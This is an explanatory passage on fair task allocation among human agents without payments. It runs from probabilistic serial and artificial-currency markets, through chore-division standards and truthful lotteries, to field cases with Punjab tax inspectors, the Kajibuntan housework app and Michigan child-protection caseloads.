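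Ana and Ben start on X and finish it after half an hour, by which time Cai has eaten half of Y. Ana then joins Cai on Y, and Ben moves to Z. Y runs out 45 minutes after the start, and all three share what is left of Z. Ana ends up with half of X and a quarter each of Y and Z, Ben with half of X and half of Z, and Cai with three quarters of Y and a quarter of Z. The principal can always find a lottery over whole assignments that gives the agents these shares as probabilities.

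The result is envy-free in expectation, because each agent eats its best available task at every moment. But the mechanism is not truthful. Suppose X costs Cai 5.5 instead of 6. An honest ranking then gives Cai an expected cost of 5.75. If Cai claims to like X best, all three agents share X, which runs out after 20 minutes. Nobody has started on Y by then, so Cai still gets half of it, along with a third of X and a sixth of Z, for an expected cost of 5.67.

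Such a lie is risky, and whether it benefits the agent depends on how much the agent minds each task. It reduces Cai's chance of getting Y, the favourite, from 3/4 to 1/2. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that no lie can improve an agent's chances at every level of its ranking. Charikar and colleagues cite Kojima and Manea's result that honesty becomes the best strategy once there are enough copies of each type of task.

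Hylland and Zeckhauser's mechanism also uses the strength of preferences. Each agent receives the same budget of artificial money, which has no other use, and spends it on chances of getting tasks. The principal calculates prices from the agents' reports so that the chances sold for each task add up to one. With a budget of 1 each, the prices for Ana, Ben and Cai are 1.75 for X, 1.25 for Y and nothing for Z. Ana buys a 43% chance of X and a 20% chance of Y, Ben a 57% chance of X, and Cai an 80% chance of Y. Each agent gets Z with the remaining probability. Nobody envies anyone else, since each could have bought the others' chances with the same budget.

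The market helps most when agents rank tasks alike but differ in how strongly they prefer one task to another. Suppose three agents all value X at 1 and Z at 0. Two of them value Y at 0.1, and the third values it at 0.8. Mechanisms that use only the rankings, such as random priority and probabilistic serial, give each agent a one-third chance of each task, worth 0.37 to the first two and 0.60 to the third. At prices of 2 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z, the first two would each buy a one-half chance of X, and the third would buy Y outright. Their expected benefits would rise to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

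In general, no other lottery could make one agent better off on average without making another worse off, a property called ex ante Pareto efficiency. This isn't the same as the lowest total cost, however:

| Expected cost | Ana | Ben | Cai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 4.67 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 15.17 |
| Probabilistic serial | 4.25 | 5.00 | 5.75 | 15.00 |
| Artificial money | 5.00 | 4.71 | 5.60 | 15.31 |
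| Optimal assignment | 2 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

Ana would save the most by avoiding Z, but her budget is no larger than the others'.

An agent can also gain by misreporting her costs to move the prices. If Ana claims that X costs her 3 instead of 2, the price of X falls to 1.64 and the price of Y rises to 1.36. Her expected cost drops from 5.00 to 4.94. In a large market, one agent hardly affects prices, so *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (Vazirani and Yannakakis, 2020) describes the mechanism as "incentive compatible in the large".

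The prices are also hardest to compute in large markets. *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, 2026) proved that finding them exactly is as hard as finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game. The paper's fast algorithm leaves each agent at most about 0.076 short of the best it could afford, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lets agents overspend by up to the same amount. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) showed that a fast algorithm can find exact prices if each agent sorts the tasks into two levels, good and bad, but that adding a third level in between makes even a close approximation hard to compute.

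### Zhou's theorem and the cost of strategic reports

Lin Zhou proved that no mechanism without payments can be truthful, treat agents alike and be ex ante Pareto efficient all at once. Random priority isn't ex ante efficient, as the example with three identical rankings shows. The artificial market isn't truthful. A fixed order of choice is truthful and efficient, but it favours agents who choose earlier.

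A principal might therefore accept some lying in the hope of a better assignment. In *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2015) studied equilibria of strategic reporting, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own report. They measured the price of anarchy, the worst-case ratio between the optimal welfare and the welfare in the worst equilibrium. It is of order √*n* for both random priority and probabilistic serial. No mechanism has a lower order, even if it is not truthful or asks for numbers instead of rankings. Without a lottery, the price of anarchy is at least of order *n*².

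The proof uses agents whose behaviour does not reveal how strongly they prefer one task to another. There are 10,000 agents in 100 groups of 100, and each agent's benefits add up to 1. Each group has its own favourite task, which its members like very slightly more than the others, and they value all the others equally. In any equilibrium, at least one member of each group gets the favourite with a probability of at most 1%. The equilibrium stays the same if this agent in each group instead values only the favourite, because the agent still wants the highest possible chance of getting that task and has no reason to change its report. Welfare is then at most 3, although giving these 100 agents their favourites would yield 100.

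The best equilibrium can be much better than the worst. For example, the principal could pick one agent at random, give it its favourite task and let it decide what everyone else gets. That agent doesn't care about the rest of the assignment, so it may choose an excellent one or a terrible one. Under this mechanism, the best equilibrium achieves a constant share of the optimum, whereas the worst can fall short by a factor of order *n*. Even the best equilibrium can fall short by a factor of order √*n* under random priority, probabilistic serial and any other mechanism in which each agent can guarantee itself at least an equal chance of every task.

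### Tax inspectors who choose by performance

Choosing in turn is truthful as long as the agents' rankings of the tasks don't affect the order, so the principal can use the order as a reward. In *Making Moves Matter*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) tested this with property-tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan. Each inspector runs a "circle", an area with 2,000 to 10,000 properties. About a third of inspectors normally move each year through an opaque process open to political influence.

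Khan and colleagues randomly divided 410 circles into 41 groups of about ten, each within one metropolitan area, and then drew lots to decide which groups would join the scheme. At the start of the tax year, inspectors in the chosen groups learned that they would choose their next posting in order of performance, measured in some groups by growth in tax collected and in others by growth in the assessed tax base. The other groups kept the usual system. After a new draw in the second year, some circles joined for the first time, some left and some stayed in.

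In the first year, revenue was about 5% higher under the scheme than in the control group and grew 41% faster. In circles that joined in the second year, revenue was nearly 10% higher and grew 30% faster. Nobody in these groups had yet moved under the scheme, so the gains reflect extra effort rather than a better match between inspectors and circles. In an earlier experiment in largely the same places, bonuses that nearly doubled tax staff's wages raised revenue by a similar amount, whereas the choice of postings added nothing to the wage bill.

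The strength of the incentive depends on other inspectors' preferences and performance. Someone whose favourite circle is unpopular will get it without trying, and someone far ahead of or behind the rest has little reason to work harder. Before the experiment, 53% of inspectors ranked their current circle first, and the average correlation between the rankings of two inspectors in the same group was 0.22. Khan and colleagues used these rankings and past results to predict who would respond most. Their predictions worked best when they assumed that inspectors could foresee each other's performance but not each other's preferences. Under three other assumptions about what inspectors knew, the relationship was not statistically significant, so this evidence is weaker than that for the average effect.

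Circles that took part only in the first year still had about 11% more revenue than the control group in the second year. Part of this may have come from better postings, but inspectors had also added new properties to the tax rolls, which continued to bring in revenue. Circles that took part in both years did no better than those that took part once, and their estimated gain was lower, at about 4%. By the second year, inspectors may have learned what others wanted, or become discouraged at having to defend a posting they had just earned. Khan and colleagues suggest running such a scheme only every few years.

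Khan and colleagues calculated that only 15% of inspectors could have moved to a circle they preferred without making anyone worse off, so most of the scheme's rewards came at another inspector's expense. The government was also fortunate that the top performers tended to choose circles with a large tax base, where good work brings in more money. If a school system let its best teachers choose first, they might leave the schools that need them most.

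## Dividing chores fairly

Kajibuntan is a Japanese web app that suggests how couples can share housework. Ayumi Igarashi, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, developed it with volunteers from the nonprofit Code for Japan as part of a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) programme. The app acts as the principal, though couples can swap chores in its proposal or ignore it.

Igarashi and Yokoyama (2023), in *Kajibuntan*, describe how it works. The couple choose the chores they want to share from a list of 52. Each partner enters how long each chore would take and clicks "like", "neutral" or "dislike". Early testers struggled to put a single number on the burden of a chore, so the app calculates one by multiplying the time by 1, 2 or 3. Suppose Fay and Gus give these answers:

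| | Hours | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 4 | likes it: 4 | dislikes it: 12 |
| Laundry | 2 | neutral: 4 | neutral: 4 |
| Cleaning | 3 | dislikes it: 9 | neutral: 6 |
| Total | 9 | 17 | 22 |

JST's *From sharing household chores to social structure* (2023) explains that the app draws each partner's current burden as a pie chart to help the two understand each other's situation. The app then proposes a new division. It tosses a coin to pick one partner, say Fay, and starts by assigning all the chores to the other, Gus. It moves chores to Fay one at a time, beginning with the one she minds least relative to how much Gus minds it. It stops before any move that would make Fay envy Gus or widen the gap between their burdens, each measured as a share of that partner's total for all the chores.

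Cooking moves first, which leaves Fay with 24% of her total and Gus with 45% of his. Laundry moves next, which leaves Fay with 47% and Gus with 27%, so the gap narrows from 22 points to 20. Cleaning stays with Gus. The result is the same if the coin toss selects Gus.

Fay can do better by clicking "neutral" for cooking. Her reported burden for it rises to 8 and her total to 21. She still gets cooking, but adding laundry would now bring her to 57% of her reported total, so the app leaves laundry with Gus. Her true burden falls from 8 to 4, and his rises from 6 to 10. This lie also works whichever way the coin lands. Doubling all her times wouldn't help her, because the app uses only each chore's share of her total.

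To plan this, Fay needs some idea of Gus's answers, which a partner may well have. But Gus may also know that she likes cooking. Igarashi and Yokoyama call eliciting true preferences a critical challenge, but they report no test of whether users answer honestly. The app had almost 13,000 visitors in its first month, after the broadcaster NHK featured it. In about 60% of 131 questionnaire responses, users called it useful for discussing housework. According to the University of Tokyo's *Designing algorithm to split chores, create harmony in the home* (2025), some users found the input too complicated or the list of chores too detailed. These findings don't show whether couples changed who does what.

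### Standards for a good division

Three ways of dividing the same chores illustrate the main standards, using Fay's and Gus's true costs:

| Fay does | Gus does | Fay's cost | Gus's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, laundry | Cleaning | 8 | 6 |
| Cleaning | Cooking, laundry | 9 | 16 |
| Everything | Nothing | 17 | 0 |

The first division is envy-free. Gus's chore would be a burden of 9 to Fay, and her chores would be a burden of 16 to him. Without payments, though, a single chore is enough to make an envy-free division impossible.

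A weaker standard is envy-freeness up to one item, or EF1. For chores, it means that an agent's envy of any other agent would disappear if we removed one chore from the envious agent's own bundle. The second division meets EF1. Fay envies Gus, but without cleaning she would have nothing to do. Gus envies Fay, but without cooking he would bear only 4, less than the 6 he would bear from her chore. The third division fails because Fay would still bear 8 without cleaning.

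A division is proportional if each of the *n* agents finds their own share at most 1/*n* as burdensome as all the chores together. The limits here are 8.5 for Fay and 11 for Gus, so only the first division is proportional.

An agent's maximin share is the lowest cost it could guarantee itself by dividing the chores into *n* bundles and taking the one it likes least. Fay would put cleaning in one bundle and the rest in the other, so her share is 9. Gus would separate cooking from the rest, so his is 12. In the second division, Gus's cost is 4/3 of his share, and in the third, Fay's is almost 1.9 times hers.

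A division is Pareto optimal if no other division makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The second division isn't, since both agents would gain by swapping bundles. Giving Fay every chore is Pareto optimal, because any change would give Gus some work.

With more agents, even the maximin share cannot always be guaranteed. *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) gives an example with four agents and eleven chores in which every division leaves someone with at least 31/30 of their maximin share.

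### Why chores are harder than goods

For desirable items, or goods, choosing the division that maximises the product of the agents' values achieves both EF1 and Pareto optimality. Minimising the product of costs doesn't work for chores, because if Fay does everything, the product is 17 × 0 = 0, the lowest possible. The other main approach for goods uses algorithms that adjust prices and move items until the division is fair. Each step makes measurable progress, so the algorithms must stop. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) explains that this reasoning fails for chores because the steps can undo each other's progress.

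*EFX for Additive Chores* (He and Tao, 2026) shows that a division meeting EFX, a stricter standard than EF1, doesn't always exist for chores. Under EFX, envy must disappear whichever chore the envious agent drops, even the least burdensome. For goods whose values add up, nobody knows whether such a division always exists. The paper's example has four agents and 13 chores. Three big chores each have a burden of 20 for every agent. Five small chores each have a burden of 1 for the first two agents and 7 for the other two, and another five each have a burden of 7 for the first two and 1 for the other two.

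He and Tao show that one agent would have to avoid the big chores and take at least three small ones of each kind. Even without its least burdensome chore, this agent would have a burden of at least 23. The other three agents would each have one big chore and share at most two small chores of each kind. At least one of them would therefore get none of the small chores that the first agent rates at a burden of 7, and the first agent would rate that agent's whole bundle at 22 or less.

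EF1 is easier to satisfy, and Mahara proved that a division of chores that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal always exists, for any number of agents with additive costs. In the proof, each agent has a weight, and each chore goes to whoever has the lowest weighted cost for it. Any such assignment is Pareto optimal, because helping one agent without hurting another would lower the total weighted cost, which is already as low as possible.

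A chore's price is its lowest weighted cost to any agent. If Fay's weight is 0.75 and Gus's is 1, Fay gets cooking and laundry at a price of 3 each, and Gus gets cleaning at 6. An agent's weighted cost for its own bundle equals that bundle's price, and its weighted cost for another agent's bundle is at least that bundle's price. Both bundles here have a price of 6, so neither partner envies the other. If the prices were equal only after removing one chore from the higher-priced bundle, the division would be EF1.

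Weights that balance the prices are harder to find when there are many agents. An agent with a high enough weight gets no chores, since someone else can always do them at a lower weighted cost. Mahara combines this fact with the KKM lemma, a relative of the fixed-point theorems that economists use to prove that markets have equilibria. The lemma yields weights under which, for each agent, some lowest-cost assignment gives that agent a bundle priced no higher than anyone else's.

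However, when several agents tie for some chores, different agents may need those chores assigned differently. Mahara therefore changes the costs very slightly so that there are fewer tied chores than agents, then assigns the tied chores so that the prices balance to within one chore. For any fixed number of agents, a fast algorithm can find such a division.

The result assumes that the burden of a bundle is the sum of the burdens of its chores. Igarashi and Yokoyama note that some chores, such as cooking and buying groceries, take less work when done together. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) proves that when burdens overlap, even deciding whether an EF1 and Pareto optimal division exists can be NP-hard with three agents.

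### Truthful rules without a lottery

All these results assume that the agents' costs are known. In *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied what truthful rules can achieve when two agents report their costs. They turn any rule for goods into a rule for chores by treating costs as values, running the rule and then swapping the two bundles. An agent who wants little work therefore benefits from getting as much as possible before the swap, and if the rule for goods is truthful, the best way to do that is to report costs honestly.

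The swap also turns known limits for goods into limits for chores. With five or more chores, no deterministic truthful rule can always produce an EF1 division. Kajibuntan's algorithm always produces one from the reported costs, so whichever way the coin lands, some couples include a person who would gain by lying.

With two agents and *m* chores, the best deterministic truthful rule guarantees each agent a burden of at most 2 − 1/⌊*m*/2⌋ times its maximin share, where ⌊*m*/2⌋ is half of *m*, rounded down. This is 1.5 for four chores and 1.96 for the 52 chores on Kajibuntan's list. An agent who did every chore would bear at most twice its maximin share, because however the chores are split in two, one bundle carries at least half the total burden. A guarantee of 1.96 is therefore barely better for an agent than doing all the chores.

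### Equal chances for every chore

A lottery can offer more protection. *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, September 2026) presented the first mechanisms for chores that are truthful in expectation and keep every agent within a constant multiple of its maximin share, however the draw turns out. An earlier mechanism by Aziz, Li and Wu offered a guarantee that held only on average and weakened as the number of agents grew.

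A simple mechanism assigns each chore to each of *n* agents with probability 1/*n*. An agent's expected cost is then 1/*n* of its cost for doing all the chores, whatever it reports, so it can't gain or lose on average by lying.

If the principal drew a name for each chore separately, one agent might get several of the worst ones. Lin and colleagues prevent this by linking the draws:

1. The principal lists each agent's chores from most to least costly and cuts the list into blocks of *n*, adding dummy chores that cost nothing if the last block is too short.
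2. Every chore now belongs to *n* blocks, one for each agent, and every block contains *n* chores. By a classical theorem of Philip Hall, the principal can match each chore to one of its blocks so that every block gets exactly one chore.
3. The principal sets this matching aside and finds another among the remaining links between chores and blocks, until it has *n* matchings that use each link once.
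4. It picks one matching at random and gives each chore to the agent whose block it was matched to.

Each agent gets one chore from each of its blocks. The disutility of the chore from the first block is at most the agent's maximin share, since some bundle must contain its worst chore. Each later chore has no more disutility than the average chore in the previous block, so the later chores together add at most about 1/*n* of the agent's total disutility for all chores, which is also no more than its maximin share. A more careful sum gives a guarantee of 2 − 1/*n* times the maximin share.

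Giving agents equal chances works much worse for goods, where it can't guarantee more than 1/*n* of the maximin share. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) uses a more elaborate lottery to guarantee each agent a sixth of their maximin share.

### Nominating the worst chores

An agent fares worst under equal chances when it gets its most burdensome chore and one from every other block. Lin and colleagues' second mechanism rules this out by letting each agent nominate its *k* most burdensome chores. The principal picks *n* − *k* agents at random and, for each of them, divides the chores it didn't nominate into blocks of *n* − *k*. Each of these agents gets one chore from each of its blocks, and the remaining *k* agents get one leftover chore each, so no agent that gets several chores gets one it nominated.

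An agent's expected cost is 1/*n* of its total, minus 1/*n* of the cost of the chores it nominates, plus a term that depends only on the others' nominations. It therefore does best by nominating the chores that cost it most. For Ana, Ben and Cai from the opening section, with one nomination each, Ana and Cai name Z and Ben names Y. Their chances are then:

| | X | Y | Z | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
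| Ana | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.17 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5.67 |
| Cai | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5.83 |

If Ben named Z instead, his expected cost would rise to 6.

The mechanism guarantees 2 − 1/(*n* − *k*) times the maximin share if *k* is less than half of *n*. This factor is 1.5 for three agents with one nomination each and 1.83 for eleven agents with five nominations each. More nominations would leave too few agents to share most of the work. Because of this limit on *k*, the factor still approaches 2 in large groups.

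### Staying below 2 in large groups

The third mechanism again gives agents equal chances, but it uses several different lotteries to do so. In general, the principal can design a lottery so that no agent's actual cost exceeds its expected cost plus the cost of the worst chore it could get. Under equal chances, this limit is close to twice the maximin share only for agents that find a few chores very costly and many others slightly costly.

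Suppose one of 100 agents has a chore that costs 1 and 9,900 chores that cost 0.01 each. Its total is 100 and its maximin share is 1. With a 1% chance of each chore, its expected cost is 1 and its worst chore costs 1, so the limit is 2. The principal can instead toss a coin between two lotteries:

| | Chance of each of its 25 most costly chores | Chance of each other chore | Expected cost | Worst possible chore | Limit |
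|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2% | 0.5% | 0.52 | 1 | 1.52 |
| Tails | 0% | 1.5% | 1.48 | 0.01 | 1.49 |

Before the toss, the agent still has a 1% chance of each chore, so its report doesn't affect its expected cost. Lin and colleagues pair up agents of this kind and give them opposite roles, with one group of three if the number is odd. If there is only one such agent, the chances of all the others change slightly to compensate, which works if there are at least 19 agents. This gives a guarantee of 1.97. Nominations do slightly better for groups of up to 65, so together the two mechanisms guarantee 1.97 for groups of any size. Lin and colleagues say a more complicated version reaches 1.875.

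No mechanism that gives agents equal chances of getting each chore can guarantee that every agent's cost is less than 1.5 times its maximin share. Suppose three agents share four chores. The first agent's costs are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the other two each have costs of 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, so everyone's maximin share is 1. Because the chances are equal, the first agent must sometimes get the first chore. When it does, either it also gets another chore and bears a cost of at least 1.5, or the other two share the remaining three chores and one of them bears at least 1.5.

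### The best guarantee for two agents

For two agents, Lin and colleagues found a mechanism that guarantees a 4/3 approximation of the maximin share. Each agent names the chore it finds most burdensome. If they name different chores, each gets the one the other named, and the principal makes a balanced split of the rest and tosses a coin to decide who gets which half. If they name the same chore, the principal splits all the chores into two bundles, chosen so that neither bundle's burden on either agent exceeds 4/3 of that agent's maximin share, and assigns them by coin toss.

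Fay would name cleaning and Gus would name cooking. She would then cook, he would clean, and they would toss a coin for the laundry. Her expected cost would be 6 and his would be 8. Fay's earlier lie about cooking wouldn't help her, because cleaning would still be her most costly chore. If she named cooking, her expected cost would rise to 8.5.

No mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee less than 4/3. The proof uses four chores and three possible types, where *ε* is a tiny positive number:

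| Type | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 | Chore 4 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | *ε* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 + *ε* |
| Middle | 2 + *ε* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 + *ε* |
| High | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the ratio stays below 4/3, a low type must always bear a cost below 3, and the other types a cost below 4. Suppose a low type faces a middle type. If the middle type got chore 1, it could take at most one of chores 3 and 4, which would leave the low type with a cost of at least 3. The middle type therefore doesn't get chore 1, and its bundle would cost a high type at most 2. A high type facing a low type could claim to be middle, so its average cost when it reports truthfully must also be at most 2. The low type gets the remaining chores, which cost it at least 1 + *ε* on average.

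Now suppose the low type claims to be middle while facing a high type. The high type can't take chore 1, because it could then take nothing else, and a middle type would bear a burden of 4 from the remaining chores. The supposed middle type therefore gets chore 1 and at most one of chores 3 and 4. It must always get one of those two, or the low type would gain by lying. An honest middle type in the same position therefore bears a burden of 3 + *ε*.

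This middle type must not gain by claiming to be high, so when both agents report high, each agent's bundle must have an expected cost of at least 3 + *ε* for a middle type. The two bundles would then cost a middle type at least 6 + 2*ε* in total, which is impossible because all four chores together cost it only 6 + *ε*.

For larger groups, a wide gap remains between Lin and colleagues' lower bound, which is 8/7 for three agents and 13/12 for more, and the best known guarantee with public costs, which is 13/11. In *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*, Babaioff and Frosh (2026) adapted the lower-bound examples to goods and showed that, with three or more agents, no mechanism that is truthful in expectation can guarantee more than 9/10 of the maximin share, even when some division gives everyone the full share.

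### What equal chances waste

Under equal chances, Gus would have to cook half the time, even though Fay likes cooking and Gus dislikes it. Their expected costs would add up to 19.5, compared with 14 under Kajibuntan's division with honest answers. The same happens with Ana, Ben and Cai. The three matchings might be the assignments that cost 14, 15 and 23, or those that cost 17, 17 and 18, but the average is 17.33 either way:

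| | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Equal chances | 17.33 |
| One nomination each | 15.67 |
| Random priority | 15.17 |
| Optimal assignment | 14 |

Nominations recover half of the loss because Ben never gets Y and is more likely to get Z, which the other two want to avoid.

In other cases, equal chances can't keep the total cost within any fixed multiple of the optimum. Suppose two agents can each do a different chore for free and the other's chore at a cost of 1. Equal chances then lead to an expected total cost of 1, when the optimum is 0. With two agents and goods, equal chances always achieve at least half the best total value. Li and colleagues proved that a much broader class of rules has the same problem with chores. When two agents share divisible chores, no truthful rule whose shares change smoothly with the agents' reports can keep the total cost within any fixed multiple of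 the optimum.

The conflict eases if each chore places one of the same two levels of burden on each agent. For this case, Li and colleagues found a lottery that is truthful in expectation, Pareto optimal in expected burden, and EF1 in every outcome. A principal who already has a system for assigning work can also try promising agents that their workload won't get worse than it is now.

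## Child-protection investigators in Michigan

When Michigan's child-abuse hotline accepts a report, a local office gives the case to the investigator at the top of a queue, who then moves to the bottom. The investigator has 30 days to decide whether the evidence supports the allegation and whether to ask a court to place the child in foster care. Supervisors and judges rarely disagree with the investigator. In the United States, 37% of children are the subject of such an investigation by age 18, and 5% spend time in foster care.

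Rotation ignores differences in how well investigators judge different cases. Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation*, designed a replacement that accounts for these differences. The office, which is the principal, can estimate ability from past cases but doesn't know how much each investigator dislikes each kind of case. Rigid public-sector pay scales also prevent it from paying more for harder cases.

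Baron and colleagues also impose a status-quo constraint: no investigator may end up with a workload they consider heavier than under rotation. This is a participation constraint in which the outside option is the investigator's present job. It would forbid most of the rewards given to tax inspectors in Punjab, which made another inspector worse off. Child-protection agencies are short of staff, and when someone quits, the others have to take on more cases. Under rotation, some investigators get riskier cases by chance, and those whose cases were riskier by one standard deviation were about two and a half times as likely to leave at any given time.

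### Estimating ability from rotation

Investigators can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a child they place in foster care who would have been safe at home. A false negative is a child they leave at home who then suffers further maltreatment. The office can count false negatives by following the children who stay at home, but it can't count false positives because nobody sees what would have happened at home to a child in foster care.

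Rotation still allows the office to compare investigators. The queue takes no account of what a case involves, so over many cases two investigators in the same office face the same share *S* of children who would suffer maltreatment at home. Each of these children is either a false negative or a correct placement. If an investigator places a share *P* of all children and has a share *N* of false negatives, the correct placements are *S* − *N*, and the rest of the placements are false positives:

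false positives = *P* − (*S* − *N*) = *P* + *N* − *S*.

Nobody knows *S*, but it cancels out when the office compares two investigators. Suppose one places 2% of children and has 9% false negatives, while another places 3% and has 8%. Both pairs add up to 11%, so their false-positive rates are equal. If the second investigator had placed 4% with the same 8% false negatives, their false-positive rate would be one percentage point higher than the first's.

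The office needs only these differences to compare assignments. Every case has to go to someone, so adding the same unknown amount to everyone's error rate changes the total for every assignment equally. The Hungarian algorithm relies on the same fact when it subtracts a number from a whole column.

The comparison works only if the queue assigns cases regardless of their nature. Baron and colleagues therefore leave out sexual-abuse cases, which tend to go to experienced staff, and repeat reports, which usually return to the original investigator. They also assume that investigators affect later maltreatment only through the decision to place a child. Earlier research in Michigan supports this assumption, as it found that the other services investigators can recommend have little effect.

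"Allocating Tasks to Agents with Private Preferences and Abilities" measures maltreatment by whether there is a new investigation within six months. The first investigator doesn't decide whether someone makes a new report or whether the hotline accepts it, so the measure is hard to manipulate. However, it misses maltreatment that nobody reports.

The office must also decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Baron and colleagues count a false negative as a quarter as bad as a false positive. They base this weight on current practice, in which investigators place only 3.2% of children although 16.4% of those left at home face a new investigation within six months. This is a debatable way to value a missed case of abuse, and they leave the final choice to the agency. Roughly halving or doubling the weight hardly changes how the investigators rank.

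An algorithm predicts the risk of further maltreatment from the details of each report, and the quarter of cases with the highest predicted risk are classified as high-risk. Some investigators have a comparative advantage in these cases, meaning that they perform better on them relative to low-risk cases than their colleagues do. Investigators whose comparative advantage is one standard deviation larger have 2.0 percentage points fewer false negatives and 2.3 points fewer false positives on high-risk cases. They seem to do slightly worse on low-risk cases, but that difference is not statistically significant.

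### Two personal exchange rates

An investigator's type is their relative cost, the number of low-risk cases that are as burdensome as one high-risk case. In a survey that Baron and colleagues ran with the state, answers varied widely and averaged about 3.6. One investigator called low-risk cases "a bit of a mental break".

Under the new mechanism, each investigator can keep the usual caseload or trade cases at one of two personal exchange rates. The first rate is the number of low-risk cases an investigator can drop for each extra high-risk case. The second is the number of low-risk cases an investigator must take on for each high-risk case they give up.

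Suppose the usual caseload is 10 high-risk and 30 low-risk cases, and three investigators all have rates of 1.5 and 3. The table gives their workloads, measured in low-risk cases, if they keep the usual caseload or trade as far as they can in either direction:

| | Relative cost | Usual caseload | 30 high-risk cases | 60 low-risk cases | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | 1.2 | 42 | 36 | 60 | Take more high-risk cases |
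| Ida | 2 | 50 | 60 | 60 | Keep the usual caseload |
| Jon | 4 | 70 | 120 | 60 | Give up high-risk cases |

Each extra high-risk case adds 1.2 to Hal's workload and takes 1.5 off it. Anyone with a relative cost below 1.5 gains by trading for more high-risk cases, as Hal does, and anyone with a relative cost above 3 gains by trading for fewer, as Jon does.

If everyone in the office had these rates, no trade would be possible. Hal would give up 1.5 low-risk cases for each high-risk case he took from Jon, but Jon would have to take on 3, and every case must go to exactly one person. So the rates must differ between investigators. Suppose Kay, who is especially good at high-risk cases, has rates of 3 and 5 and a relative cost of 2. She can take Jon's 10 high-risk cases and give him her 30 low-risk ones. Her workload falls from 50 to 40 and Jon's from 70 to 60, while Hal and Ida keep their usual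 caseloads. Ida has the same relative cost as Kay but a worse first rate, because she is not as good at high-risk cases.

Choosing the first rate involves a trade-off. Suppose the office knows only that relative costs are spread evenly between 1 and 4. At a rate of 1.5, one investigator in six would want more high-risk cases, and each could take 20 before running out of low-risk cases to drop. At a rate of 3, two in three would want more, but each could take only 10. Averaged over all investigators, the higher rate doubles the extra high-risk cases each takes from 3.3 to 6.7, but quadruples the low-risk cases each drops from 5 to 20.

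The second rate lets the office influence who gives up high-risk cases without changing the first offer. With a single rate of 1.5 for both directions, five in six investigators would want to give up high-risk cases. Raising the second rate to 3 would reduce that share to a third. An artificial-currency market would instead use one rate for everybody and respond only to investigators' preferences, not to how well they handle the cases.

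Baron and colleagues proved that two rates per investigator are enough when there are many investigators and the distribution of relative costs meets certain conditions. In that case, no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism that sorts cases into the same two groups and respects the status quo can do better. Without those conditions, the best mechanism may need up to four rates for some investigators.

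### Running the mechanism in an office

The office announces the rates, asks the investigators which way they want to trade, and uses a linear programme to decide how much of each trade to carry out. If Jon asks to give up high-risk cases, his workload will be between 60 and 70. It will be exactly 70 if he keeps his usual caseload, and 70 or more if he asks for extra high-risk cases. The worst result of his honest choice is at least as good for him as the best result of any other choice, so the mechanism is obviously strategy-proof.

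The office can't do worse than rotation either, because it can always leave everyone with the usual caseload. This holds even if the office misjudges the distribution of relative costs, although it may then set poor rates and get fewer useful trades.

The example so far assumes that the year's cases all arrive at once. Because they actually arrive over time, the office has to forecast how many will come, set a target for each investigator, and assign each new case to whoever has received the smallest share of their target for that type of case. If Kay has had 9 of her 20 high-risk cases and Ida has had 5 of her 10, the next one goes to Kay. Forecasts are inexact, so an investigator can end up slightly worse off than under rotation. In the simulation, no investigator was worse off by more than the equivalent of 10 low-risk cases, compared with an average workload of 562.

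### What the simulation found

Baron and colleagues simulated the mechanism on a sample of 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators, drawn from Michigan's records from 2008 to 2016. They set the rates using a random half of each investigator's cases and measured the results on the other half, so that chance results in the first half wouldn't inflate the gains. Cases could move only between investigators in the same county.

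*Mechanism Reform*, the September 2024 version of the study, reported that false positives fell by 11%, false negatives by 1% and placements by 2%. The September 2025 revision took relative costs from the survey answers and found larger gains. When it instead assumed that relative costs were spread evenly between 1 and 2, the results were almost the same as in 2024.

| | 2024 version | 2025 revision | 2025 revision, if the office knew every relative cost |
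|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | −11% | −13.9% | −39.2% |
| False negatives | −1% | −1.5% | −4.3% |
| Placements | −2% | −2.6% | −6.6% |

The middle column amounts to 1,017 fewer false positives, 755 fewer false negatives and 262 fewer placements over almost nine years. The first figure follows from the other two, because correctly placing 755 more children while placing 262 fewer in total means wrongly placing 1,017 fewer.

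The percentage for false positives is less certain than the count, because it requires an estimate of how many false positives there were to begin with. Baron and colleagues estimated this by extrapolating from investigators who placed very few children to one who placed none. This gave an *S* of 16.7%, which implies that false positives make up about 2.3% of all cases. Since investigators place only 3.2% of children, most placements would then be mistakes. But a child counts as safe under this measure whenever no new investigation would have followed within six months.

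With the chosen weights, the mechanism reduces the combined total of the two kinds of mistake by 5.9%. The reduction would be 16.7% if the office knew every investigator's preferences. Small offices also limit the gains, because investigators who want to trade may not find a match. In the five largest counties, false positives fell by 23%. Sorting cases into four risk groups instead of two would raise the total gain by only about 14%, even if preferences were known.

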